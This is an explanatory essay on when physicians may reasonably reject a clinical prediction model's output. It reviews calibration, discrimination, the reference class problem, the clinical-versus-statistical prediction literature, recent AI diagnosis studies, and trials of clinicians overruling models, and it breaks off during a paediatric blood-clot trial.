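# Clinical judgment versus algorithmic prediction: when may a physician reject a valid model output?

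## What is a valid model output, and what does it mean to reject one?

A clinical prediction model is a formula that takes recorded facts about a patient and returns a probability, either that a disease is already present or that something will happen later, such as death in hospital or the return of a cancer. Physicians use these probabilities to decide whom to test, treat or watch, but sometimes a physician seeing the patient thinks the number is wrong. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews about a century of comparisons in which formulas mostly equalled or beat human experts. Still, a formula with an excellent record can be wrong about one patient, and the physician may be able to tell.

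*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, but notes that very few models of any kind reach routine practice.

### From a record to a probability

Ovarian tumours make a fairly typical case. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, built models that estimate the chance that a suspicious tumour is malignant, which bears on whether to refer the woman to a specialist cancer surgeon. Their preferred model uses six facts: her age, the diameter of the lesion, the share of it that is solid tissue, the level of a blood marker named CA125, whether both ovaries have tumours, and whether the ultrasound shows small projections with blood flow. The method is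 logistic regression. In its simplest form it multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₆x₆))

Each x is a recorded fact, and each b is a weight. A computer searches for the weights that best fit what happened to past patients. Newer machine-learning methods replace the weighted sum with something much harder to write down, but they also turn recorded facts into a probability.

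Two patients with the same recorded facts therefore get the same number. Recht derives the best value for that number. Suppose a fraction q of all patients with a given record have the event, and the model gives each of them the probability p. The Brier score, a common way to score predictions, averages the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). For this group the average is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. So the best possible output by this score is the frequency of the event among patients with that record. Something the patient's wife mentioned in the corridor doesn't change that output unless someone entered it in the record.

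### Ranking patients and counting them

Statisticians distinguish between how well a model ranks patients by risk and how accurately it estimates the size of that risk.

*Discrimination* is how well a model orders patients by risk. For example, suppose a model scores five patients, two of whom go on to have the event. It gave those two 30% and 10%, and the other three 20%, 5% and 2%. Pairing each patient who had the event with each patient who did not gives six pairs. In five of them, the patient who had the event got the higher score (the exception is the 10% against the 20%). The c statistic, the usual measure of discrimination, is therefore five out of six, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every patient who had the event scored above every patient who did not.

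*Calibration* is how closely the predicted risks match the observed event rates. A model is calibrated at a score of 8% if about 8 of every 100 patients with that score have the event. If only 2 do, it is miscalibrated at that score, however well it ranks patients. Halving all five scores in the example above would leave the c statistic at 0.83, because the order would not change. *Prognostic models predicting clinical outcomes in patients diagnosed with visceral leishmaniasis*, a systematic review, gives an extreme example in which a model that puts the risk of death at 20% when the true risk is 2% may still discriminate perfectly.

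*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and deaths had fallen to 2.8%. A surgeon who thought EuroSCORE's predictions were too high in 2011 would have been right on average. The c statistic, the most popular measure of the model's quality, did not reveal the problem, since it stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.

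That surgeon, though, would only have been correcting a faulty instrument. The more difficult disagreement is with a model whose numbers hold up.

### Valid for whom, and when

A *valid output* is a prediction from a model that has proved accurate on patients like the one the physician is treating. Accuracy here includes calibration as well as discrimination, because a physician who acts on a predicted risk of 8% needs the actual risk to be close to 8%.

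A model is valid in this sense only for a particular population, place and date. Collins and colleagues think calling a model simply "validated" is unhelpful and arguably misleading, because performance varies between settings and nobody can prove a model valid everywhere. Van Calster and colleagues give some reasons why performance varies. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at the oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres, so a model tuned to oncology centres may give misleading predictions elsewhere.

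The facts that go into the formula vary too. In another study, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals recorded whether women were taking hormonal therapy. The share of patients reporting it ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, and a follow-up found that clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly. Clinicians also disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A "no" in a medical record can therefore mean either that something is absent or that nobody really asked about it.

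### A group's 8% and one patient

If the model meets these conditions and is well calibrated in this hospital this year, an output of 8% means that about 8 of every 100 patients with similar records will have the event, though each individual patient will either have it or not.

Some people conclude from this that the 8% is not about her at all. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1942 called it a fallacy to reason that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought that the delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to, and that only the pattern of his own life determines which. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the medical version of this complaint. If every patient is unique, he asked, what use is a physician's experience, which also consists of other patients? I have no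 good answer to Hill, and physicians who appeal to their experience assume every day that what happened to other patients is relevant to the current one.

Hill's reply doesn't specify which other patients to count. The same woman belongs to many groups, and the event may be common in some and rare in others. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which Hans Reichenbach described in 1949. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates it with the risk that a man named Sam will die within twelve months. An analyst can match Sam with people of his age, sex, smoking, drinking and exercise habits, and use their death rate. The rate changes if the analyst adds or drops one of these characteristics, and if the analyst matches on everything, the group shrinks to Sam alone.

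Choosing the narrowest group with enough data does not always help either. *Objective consequentialism and the plurality of chances* describes a patient choosing between two drugs. Drug A may do better among educated white women living in Boston, and drug B among educated white women under 40. The patient belongs to both groups, and nobody has data on women who belong to both.

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much one patient's estimated risk can vary between models. They trained 59,400 models from the same six starting predictors, varying the statistical method, the handling of measurements and missing data, and the hospital that supplied the training patients, and ran them all on the same 100 women. With training sets of 10,000 patients, the average c statistic was 0.93, which is very good. Yet the middle 95% of the estimates for a single woman spanned 39 percentage points on average,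 and for one woman nearly the whole scale. With a 10% risk as the cut-off for surgery, an average of 11% of the models would have led to a different decision from the majority.

Those figures probably overstate what a careful hospital would face. The large training sets were synthetic, malignancy was common (37%), which widens the ranges, and some of the 59,400 models performed too poorly on the group as a whole to justify using them. But excluding those models does not change the basic finding that two models can be equally useful across a population and give different predictions for the same woman. Barreñada and colleagues still argue that usefulness across the population is enough to justify a policy of using such a model.

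*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that the reference class problem is a real problem. It recommends choosing a method expected to be calibrated on the sets of cases one cares about, since different methods can be calibrated on different sets. This advice is sensible when someone has counted outcomes in the relevant set, but it is less helpful to a physician whose patient belongs to a set that the records don't identify, such as people who conceal how much they drink.

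Dawid treats risk as relative to information. Suppose two forecasters are both well calibrated, but one has only the patient's record and the other has the record plus some further facts. Among the patients to whom the first gives a 40% risk, the second will give some a higher risk and some a lower one, averaging 40%. Neither forecaster is mistaken. In the same way, 8% can be the correct risk given a certain record, while a better-informed figure for one patient with that record is 1% or 30%. Dawid says that whoever has the deeper information should use it.

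But he warns that assessments based on very detailed personal information become a matter of clinical judgment, and such judgments can be very far from valid no matter how confident the person making them is. A physician who replaces the model's 8% with another estimate usually lacks the count of past patients that supports the model's figure.

### Prediction, recommendation and decision

So far the output has been only a probability, but many tools add advice. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) discusses IDx-DR, a system with US regulatory approval that screens adults with diabetes for damage to the retina. Its result comes with advice to see a specialist or return for another scan in six months. The finding about the eye is the *prediction* (here a diagnostic one), the advice is the *recommendation*,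 and what the physician and patient then do is the *decision*.

To turn a probability into a recommendation, somebody has to set a *treatment threshold*, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. *The use and drawbacks of risk-grouping in prediction models* gives the example of extra treatment to stop a cancer from returning. A patient who dreads the cancer may want the treatment once the five-year risk of recurrence reaches 5%, while one who dreads the treatment may want it only if the risk is above 35%.

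The threshold reflects a trade-off between B, the benefit of treatment to someone who would otherwise have the event, and H, its harm to someone who would not. At the threshold t, the expected benefit equals the expected harm, so t × B = (1 − t) × H and B/H = (1 − t)/t. For the patient with the 5% threshold, the ratio is 19, meaning she would accept 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. For the patient at 35%, it is a little under 2. A statistician can estimate from past outcomes how often the cancer returns, but not how much a patient minds the treatment. A physician can therefore accept the prediction and still have good reason to question the recommendation.

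### Disbelieving, declining and adjusting

*Rejection* means setting a model's output aside. Many studies call it an override, and the word covers some quite different acts.

A physician may reject a model's output because they think the probability is wrong for a particular patient. For example, the model may give a risk of 8%, and the physician may disagree, usually because of *private information*, a fact about the patient that the physician knows and the model's inputs lack. The physician is then making a prediction. One case rarely shows whether it was right, since a patient with a true risk of 8% will usually be fine, but it is possible to count how often such predictions are right over many patients.

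The physician may also accept the 8% estimate but decline the action. The patient may fear the treatment more than the disease, or have another illness that makes the treatment dangerous. The dispute is then over the threshold for acting, so counting how many patients had the event would not by itself show that the physician chose badly.

A physician may also adjust the model's estimate partway, treating it as strong evidence and the private information as further evidence. Dawid recommends something close to this when he imagines assessing a prisoner up for parole. He says the rate of violence among similar prisoners should "inform, but not directly constrain" his forecast. The size of the adjustment depends on how strongly the new fact is associated with the outcome, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. An adjustment changes the patient's care only if it moves the estimated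 risk across the treatment threshold. If treatment starts at 10%, lowering the estimate from 30% to 20% doesn't change the decision to treat.

A hospital log that records only whether the physician followed the recommendation does not distinguish between these acts. It also misses adjustments too small to cross the threshold, and physicians who disbelieved the number but followed the recommendation anyway.

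### Two invented patients

Alcohol withdrawal after surgery is a good test case because patients often have reason to keep quiet about the most important fact, their drinking. An operation forces heavy drinkers to stop abruptly, which can cause withdrawal and, at its worst, delirium tremens, a dangerous state of confusion. *Pre-treatment clinical assessment in head and neck cancer*, a UK guideline, reports that 6% of untreated alcohol-dependent patients develop clinically relevant symptoms, and that the death rate from acute withdrawal around major surgery is up to 10%. If the team finds the dependence beforehand, it can plan detoxification, give preventive treatment and watch the patient more closely. But routine assessment misses between 1% and 24% of surgical patients with a history of alcohol use disorder, according to *Intraoperative Alcohol Withdrawal Syndrome*, a case report.

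A threshold is needed because giving everyone the preventive drugs would be a poor solution. These drugs are usually benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. *Chlordiazepoxide-induced delirium in a patient undergoing alcohol withdrawal*, another case report, notes that they can worsen delirium in severely ill patients who are not in withdrawal.

Researchers have built models similar to the one this example requires. *Development and Validation of a Routine Electronic Health Record-Based Delirium Prediction Model* (Holler, Ludema and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for predicting delirium after surgery from routine records. *Common Laboratory Parameters Are Useful for Screening for Alcohol Use Disorder* (Pinar-Sanchez, Bermejo López and colleagues, 2022) uses ordinary laboratory tests to screen for problem drinking.

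The model, the patients and all the numbers in this example are imaginary. The model uses a patient's record to predict the risk of alcohol withdrawal after planned surgery if nobody takes preventive steps, and it is valid for the hospital that uses it. The condition that nobody takes preventive steps matters because, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, staff who act on a model's warnings prevent some of the events, and the predictions may then look too high. Preventive care is worth giving when the risk is above 5%.

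Patient A scores 2%, which does not support preventive care. But the physician has reason to think the patient drinks heavily, and his record doesn't show it. Rejecting the output here means giving him preventive care anyway.

Patient B scores 8%, partly because of abnormal blood tests. The output supports preventive care, but the physician is sure that the patient "is not a drinker". Rejecting the output would mean withholding that care. The model already includes the blood tests, so the physician needs another reason to reject it. That reason might come from a careful conversation with the patient about alcohol, or only from the impression she makes.

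## How accurate is clinical judgment compared with a model?

A physician who is sure that Patient B is not a drinker is making a prediction that contradicts the formula's. Researchers have been comparing human predictions with those of formulas since the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would reoffend after parole. Burgess chose 21 factors, such as the type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every factor in his favour. Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

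The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies of this kind in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. By "clinical" he meant an expert's informal judgment, and by "statistical" a fixed procedure based on how often things happened in the past. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his tally of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the statistical predictions roughly equalled or beat the clinicians'. Nearly all of the studies predicted success in training or school, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl thought this range too narrow for a sweeping conclusion, and he complained that he knew too little about how skilled the clinicians were.

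### Counting the contests

The best-known later review is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which William Grove, David Zald and colleagues published in 2000. It covered 136 studies that compared human judges with a formula at predicting human health or behaviour, using the same people or comparable samples. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were clearly better in 46% of the studies, the clinicians were clearly better in about 6%, and the two were roughly equal in the other 48%. Recht gives the margin for a clear win as five percentage points, but the paper's own cut-off works out at nine or ten.

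In a later preface to his book, Meehl wrote that not more than 5% of these 136 studies favoured the clinician. That is nearly right, but about half of the studies were ties, so a reader who sees only the preface could easily overestimate how often the formula won.

In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues reviewed 67 studies from 56 years of research and found much the same among mental health practitioners. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest criteria, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. Recht reports that 52% of these comparisons favoured the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician.

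A physician who disagrees with a formula, and knows nothing else about the disagreement, should expect the formula to be at least as accurate as their own judgment. But this expectation rests on averages over many kinds of prediction, and relatively few of those resemble the predictions a physician makes with a patient in the room.

### Why a simple sum can beat an expert

Burgess's method only counted points, but it could compete with a trained psychiatrist partly because it was consistent. A formula gives a fact the same weight every time, whereas an expert weights it differently from one case to the next. Meehl described a study in which skilled readers of case files rated clients on several factors after reading notes from a first interview. A crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a new sample of 47 people. When the same readers predicted progress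 directly from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one another. They could evidently recognise the relevant factors but were bad at combining them.

Formulas also start from the *base rate*, or how common the outcome is among patients in general. A model fitted to past patients, for example, has their average survival built into it. Clinicians often seem not to start from the base rate. *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* reports that their intuitive survival estimates in palliative cancer care are mostly inaccurate and tend to be too optimistic.

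A physician could correct such a habit with enough feedback, but physicians often don't learn what happens to patients after they go home or to another hospital. Fitting a model, by contrast, means comparing its predictions with every recorded outcome.

### Recht's explanation

Recht offers a more general explanation, which is that the way Meehl's contests are set up makes formulas win almost by definition. Each contest has a small number of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner reoffends or not. Both sides are supposed to use the same machine-readable information, and the side that does better on average wins.

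Given those rules, the earlier result for the Brier score holds for any other score that the judges fix in advance. The best prediction for people with the same record depends only on the scoring rule and how often the event happened among them. The best possible method is therefore a table of frequencies, which a clinician who has only the same record can match but not beat. Recht uses the term *metrical determinism* for the idea that choosing the measure of success settles which method will do best.

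Only a table compiled after all the outcomes are known is unbeatable. A formula used in practice has to estimate the frequencies from earlier patients, and a clinician may well do better if there were too few of them or if patients have changed since. Recht's argument explains why formulas generally have the advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular formula will beat a particular physician, so the many ties don't contradict it.

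Some of a physician's work clearly satisfies the conditions. Whether a patient has a clot in the lung, or will be back in hospital within a month, is a question with two possible answers, and someone can check which was right. But Meehl himself thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, and much of any consultation is spent working out which question to ask.

The requirement that data be machine-readable is looser than it was in 1954, because software can now process written notes as well as numbers. But someone still has to observe the patient and write the observation down. A comparison that gives the physician and the model identical information cannot show whether to believe the physician or the record about Patient A's drinking.

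Of these conditions, Recht most dislikes scoring by averages. He says that people care about how a decision affects them, and that physicians often consider benefits the score leaves out. Meehl answered part of this by saying that if a clinician insists "this one is different", we can count how often the clinician is right when saying so, and ignore the claim if the record is poor. His answer seems right for forecasts, but it doesn't address the physician who accepts the forecast and declines the treatment. Recht's complaint has more force in that case.

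### Readmission after an organ transplant

Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, describe a medical comparison that meets all of Recht's conditions. (Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues circulated an earlier version under the same title in 2022.) The task was to predict whether a patient who had received a new kidney, liver or heart at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Of 1,537 patients, 23% did.

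The team trained several statistical methods on three quarters of the patients and tested them on the rest, repeating this over five different splits. The best was XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees. Its c statistic was 0.84 overall, but ranged from about 0.98 for livers to 0.67 for hearts, of which there were only 136.

Thirty-eight clinicians with an average of 17 years' experience reviewed 83 of the patients on a screen. About two thirds were physicians, and the rest were advanced practice providers, who are clinicians without a medical degree. They had the same information as the algorithm and chose a risk band for each patient (0 to 10%, 10 to 20%, and so on). Their c statistic was 0.55, hardly better than chance. It rose to 0.61 when they answered again after seeing the algorithm's estimate.

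The experts' reasoning fits the explanations above quite well. They paid most attention to the patient's average blood sugar and history of diabetes, whereas the algorithm relied heavily on the highs, lows and swings in blood sugar during the hospital stay. Two experts reviewing the same patient agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.094, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts also tended to overestimate risk, rating it higher than the algorithm did in 62% of the evaluations of patients who did not return.

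The 12 transplant specialists among the 38 experts had a c statistic of 0.65, so the overall result doesn't show that transplant doctors can't predict readmission. The other 26 were specialists in endocrinology, which covers diabetes and other hormonal disorders, and their c statistic was 0.51. Both figures are uncertain because the published percentages imply that only 24 of the 125 evaluations concerned a patient who was readmitted. The algorithm's 0.84 also comes from a larger set of test patients than the 83 whom the experts reviewed. The gap between the algorithm and the experts is probably too wide to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

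Dean and colleagues then combined the two into what they call a "centaur", after the mixed teams of people and computers in chess. It scored 0.864, a gain of 2.4 percentage points over the algorithm alone.

To build the centaur, the researchers fitted a simple linear formula to the experts' answers, used it to estimate what an expert would have said about each of the 1,537 patients, and gave that estimate to the algorithm as one more input. Despite the name, no physician conferred with the algorithm about a patient. The estimate alone scored only 0.57. It is calculated entirely from the patient's record, so it cannot include anything a clinician noticed at the bedside, and on Recht's argument it could not improve an ideal table of frequencies. It presumably helped because 1,537 patients are too few for an algorithm to find every useful pattern by itself. The result is decent evidence that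 expert opinion can help in building a model, but it is not evidence about whether a physician with private information should reject one.

In the survey, the experts also said what they would change if they knew that a patient was at high risk of readmission. In 40% of cases they would have changed nothing. In the others they proposed measures such as tighter control of blood sugar, more teaching about treatment, a longer stay or help at home. Nobody scored the experts on these responses, which were open-ended, unlike a yes-or-no prediction of readmission.

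### What more information does

A transplant physician could fairly object that she doesn't judge her own patients from laboratory values alone, because she also talks to them and may learn that one isn't taking his medication. Dean and colleagues accept that their comparison leaves out such knowledge. The experts they surveyed named adherence to medication and the patient's social circumstances among the factors missing from the data.

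Some of Meehl's studies tested whether this sort of extra information helps, though with students rather than patients. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term grades by putting their high-school rank and an aptitude score into a formula. The university's counsellors had both numbers as well as further tests, an eight-page form the student had filled in, an interviewer's notes and their own interview. For the men, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.35 with the actual grades and the clerk's correlated 0.45. For the women, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.70. Neither method was significantly better, so the additional material gave the counsellors no measurable advantage.

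In another study, 14 counsellors interviewed a total of 543 students for 45 minutes to an hour each and made each prediction immediately afterwards. A formula with two inputs had a smaller average error. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the formula, and the other three were more accurate by margins that could easily be due to chance. Grove and colleagues similarly found, across their 136 studies, that clinicians did relatively worse when the material included a clinical interview. Perhaps people give too much weight to the vivid details an interview supplies.

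This challenges the assumption that meeting a patient must improve a forecast. But a formula has an advantage in predicting school grades, because past grades contain most of the available information about future ones. A physician may learn more from examining a painful leg than a counsellor learns from talking to a freshman. In *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests that the classic experiments may not reflect the natural conditions of clinical judgment. He wanted a comparison of clinicians' normal judgment with the models on a representative sample of actual cases, but didn't know whether anyone had done one.

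*Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies, across 13 conditions, in which clinicians and a diagnostic rule assessed the same real patients. Most of the rules were short scores that a physician can work out at the bedside. The review compares how many patients the clinicians and the rules each classified as not having the disease, and how many of those patients actually had it.

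On real patients, the advantage of formulas largely disappears. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, rules and clinicians missed a similar proportion of diagnoses, and in nine of those 36 the rule also raised fewer false alarms. In eight comparisons the rule missed more diagnoses, and in only two of those did it offset this with fewer false alarms. In the remaining two comparisons, the rule missed fewer diagnoses but raised more false alarms.

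Studies of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, show that some of the differences between physicians and models come from where each draws the line for calling a patient ill. In one study of 7,940 emergency patients, physicians judged 68% to be at low risk, and 3.1% of those turned out to have a clot. The Wells score, a standard rule, gave nearly the same results, with 69% at low risk, of whom 3.2% had a clot. In another study, of 8,138 patients, a rule called PERC missed clots in only 1.3% of the patients it cleared, against 3.0% for physicians. But PERC is stricter, and cleared just 24% of patients while physicians cleared 67%. Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences they found have this cause.

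Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 studies in their review as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, and the most common problem would tend to favour the rules. But many of the clinicians had collected the rule's items in a structured way before giving their own opinion, which may have made them more careful than usual. The review also doesn't establish why clinicians did so well. They may have benefited from seeing the patient, or the rules may have been too short to do much better. Either way, the 10% advantage that Grove and colleagues found is a poor guide to what happens when an emergency physician disagrees with a diagnostic score.

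*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier summaries underestimated the accuracy of human judges because they did not correct for flaws in the design of the studies. The correction is reasonable for estimating how accurate human judgment could be under ideal measurement. But if it also removes some of the judges' own inconsistency, the corrected figure overstates how accurate their judgment is in practice.

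### Physicians against current AI systems

Until recently, someone had to convert a patient's information into numbers before a formula could use it. Language models, AI systems that take in and produce ordinary text, make much of that work unnecessary. They can also attempt to answer "what is wrong with this patient?", a question Meehl would have left to the clinician, so the comparison between clinicians and models now includes diagnosis.

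Deep learning programs, which find patterns in large amounts of data, have matched physicians in some tasks. New Zealand Geographic's *Machine medicine is catching up* summarises a 2019 meta-analysis of 14 studies, in which such programs correctly detected disease in 87% of cases and doctors in 86%.

*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) reports Microsoft's claim that its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 written cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 20% for 21 experienced physicians. The physicians could ask questions and order tests, but a program that held the case file supplied the answers and results, so they never examined or spoke to a patient. Microsoft also barred them from consulting colleagues or textbooks, which a physician with a baffling patient would normally do. The journal prints such cases because they are baffling,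 so the 20% score doesn't show how often physicians misdiagnose ordinary patients.

A later study in *Science* used o1-preview, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. According to a news report, *"Thinking" AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*, the researchers compared it with hundreds of physicians on six kinds of task, and it outperformed them on hard cases. Some of the material came from real patients, which is an improvement on invented ones, but o1-preview accepts only text, so it received this material as written records. The study therefore compared how well the model and physicians reason from written accounts, and the physicians could not examine the patients.

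In 2026, *Nature* published studies of two medical AI systems, Germany's MIRA and Google's AMIE. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA outperformed physicians at diagnosing conditions such as pancreatic cancer and pneumonia, and that AMIE's plans for tests and treatment were more accurate than physicians' plans. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* adds that every patient in both studies was a text-only simulation. Physicians therefore could not press on an abdomen or notice a tremor that the text did not mention. The experts behind both systems say the systems are not ready for real medicine.

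Critics think claims that AI outperforms doctors are inflated, and they have good grounds in the case of MAI-DxO. Carvalho and colleagues point out that bold public claims about it rested on research that had not been peer reviewed. *The AI doctor will see you now*, a study of coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Guardian* up to 2019, found that these newspapers already tended to present AI systems as better than human experts. Its authors worry that this puts the systems beyond criticism.

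The newer studies avoid some of these weaknesses. The *Science* and *Nature* papers appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and a comparison with hundreds of physicians is much more reliable than one with 21. The systems in all three papers are already out of date, so the results may well understate what the best current models can do. Physicians are unlikely to outperform models on written cases again.

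The criticism about patients still applies because physicians in these studies couldn't examine anyone, so the studies didn't test whether an examination would have changed the result. In this respect, the short rules that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, some of them decades old, were tested more rigorously than MIRA or AMIE. A language model that names the right disease in a written case may also still give poorly calibrated probabilities, so a hospital would have to check the model's calibration on the hospital's own patients.

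## What happens when clinicians overrule a model?

The experienced clinicians whom Dean and colleagues surveyed could barely tell which transplant patients would return to hospital, but one of them could still have good reason to reject the algorithm's prediction for a patient who has just admitted that he stopped taking his tablets. Physicians choose which predictions to overrule, and even a poor forecaster could choose well by departing from the model rarely, and only when she knows something decisive. A better forecaster who overrules it on every hunch could do more harm than good. Researchers therefore have to follow up the rejections themselves to find out how they turn out.

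### The outcomes nobody sees

It is difficult to tell whether physicians are right to overrule a model because hospitals often learn the outcome only for the patients they test. Suppose 100 emergency patients have identical records, and a physician tests 40 of them for a blocked heart artery. The tests find a blockage in eight, or 20%. She sends the other 60 home, and the hospital's data are the same however many of them have a blockage. That number is about 12 if she picked the 40 more or less at random, but perhaps only one or two if she picked the ones who looked ill.

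Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, where a "label" is a known outcome. A model trained on the 40 tested patients will estimate a 20% risk for all 100. The physician may have left the other 60 untested because she saw that they were well, but the model didn't have that information, so its estimate makes it look as if she neglected 60 people in considerable danger.

Treatment can also hide what would have happened without it. Patient A, the hypothetical surgical patient with a predicted 2% risk of alcohol withdrawal, gets preventive care because his physician overrules the model. If he then has no withdrawal, nobody can tell whether the care prevented it or he was never going to have it. Patient B's physician withholds the care, so her outcome without it can be observed.

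Researchers can partly get around this problem. They can follow untested patients and count who falls ill. They can use chance variation, for example by comparing similar patients who happened to arrive when a more or a less cautious team was on duty. They can also give physicians old cases with known answers, which solves the problem, but the physicians then don't see the patients and lose most of their private information.

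### Whom to test for a heart attack

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer combined the first two approaches in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), a study of emergency patients who might be having a heart attack. They built a model of each patient's risk and looked for cases where physicians' testing decisions departed from it. Physicians tested many patients with low predicted risk, who did not benefit. They also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died.

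The untested patients did not do well on average, which suggests that the physicians generally lacked reassuring information that would have justified skipping those tests. Tested and untested patients might still have differed in ways the record missed, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts on which physicians tested more readily with shifts on which they tested less readily. This comparison confirmed both findings. They think physicians think about risk too simply and give too much weight to salient symptoms such as chest pain.

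This is probably the best evidence that physicians' departures from a model are, on average, mistakes. But the physicians never saw the model's output, so they didn't reject it. A physician who sees a high risk estimate and still declines to test may have thought harder about the case, or may know something relevant.

A physician may also not react to a model's output. *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2003 study in which emergency physicians used a neural network on 432 patients with chest pain. Its output changed the care of two patients. In many of the other 430 cases, the physicians had presumably already decided to do what the output supported, so these cases can't all be counted as rejections.

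A physician may also depart from a model because she minds some errors more than others. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) warn in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* that a doctor whose information is as good as an algorithm's can look less accurate if she uses a different threshold. Such preferences can't easily explain the heart-attack results, in which physicians tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. A physician who dreads missing a heart attack should test more patients at every level of risk.

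Feng and colleagues compared an algorithm with individual doctors, using check-ups that the Chinese government offers to couples planning a pregnancy. The doctors had predicted which pregnancies would go badly, and the records showed how the pregnancies ended. In their analysis, the algorithm outperformed 46.1% of the doctors, although it was not especially good, with a c statistic a little above 0.68. When the researchers replaced those doctors' diagnoses with the algorithm's and kept everyone else's, the share of bad outcomes detected rose by 46.6% and the rate of false alarms fell by 10.1%.

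The remaining doctors were not necessarily better than the algorithm, because many had too few cases to tell. But the doctors evidently varied a great deal, with some diagnosing almost every patient as high-risk and others almost nobody. The average across all of them is therefore a poor guide to how much weight a particular doctor's disagreement with the algorithm deserves.

### Blood clots in hospitalised children

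Walker, French and colleagues (2023) gave physicians a model's advice in a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The trial, reported in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*, aimed to prevent the vein clots that some young patients develop in hospital. The model estimated each patient's risk at admission and again every day. Its c statistic in the control group was 0.80, which is fairly good, but the paper does not summarise its calibration.

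The hospital's computer assigned 17,427 stays at random to usual care or to the intervention. When a patient in the intervention group reached a predicted risk of 2.5%, a specialist in blood disorders read the record and decided whether preventive blood-thinning drugs made sense. If so, the specialist recommended them to the team in person or by phone. The team did not see the predicted risk, so it accepted or refused a colleague's recommendation rather than a number.

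The specialists were the first to set outputs aside. They worked only on weekdays, so they reviewed only 490 of the 974 high-risk patients in the intervention group. They judged 203 of these unsuitable for the drugs, for reasons such as extreme prematurity, planned surgery, poor kidney function or a raised risk of bleeding. They recommended treatment for the other 287, and the teams started it for 74 of them (25.8%).

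The trial found no benefit. Clots developed in 77 patients in the intervention group (0.9%) and 58 in the control group (0.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Frequent refusals of the recommendation are unlikely to be the main reason, though Walker and colleagues think they were, because only nine of the 213 patients whose teams refused it developed a clot. If the drugs had prevented all nine, the intervention group would still have had 68 clots, ten more than the control group. Of the 77 patients with clots in the intervention group, 55 were high-risk patients for whom the specialists had recommended nothing, either because they judged the drugs unsuitable or because they never reviewed the case.

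The results don't establish whether the teams were right to refuse. Clots developed in 4.2% of the patients whose teams refused and in 9.5% of those whose teams agreed. This could mean that teams recognised the patients in real danger and treated them, but the comparison rests on nine clots in one group and seven in the other. After adjusting for predicted risk, Walker and colleagues found no difference between either group and the high-risk controls. For patients whose teams refused, the odds of a clot could plausibly be anywhere from well under half the controls' odds to two thirds higher.

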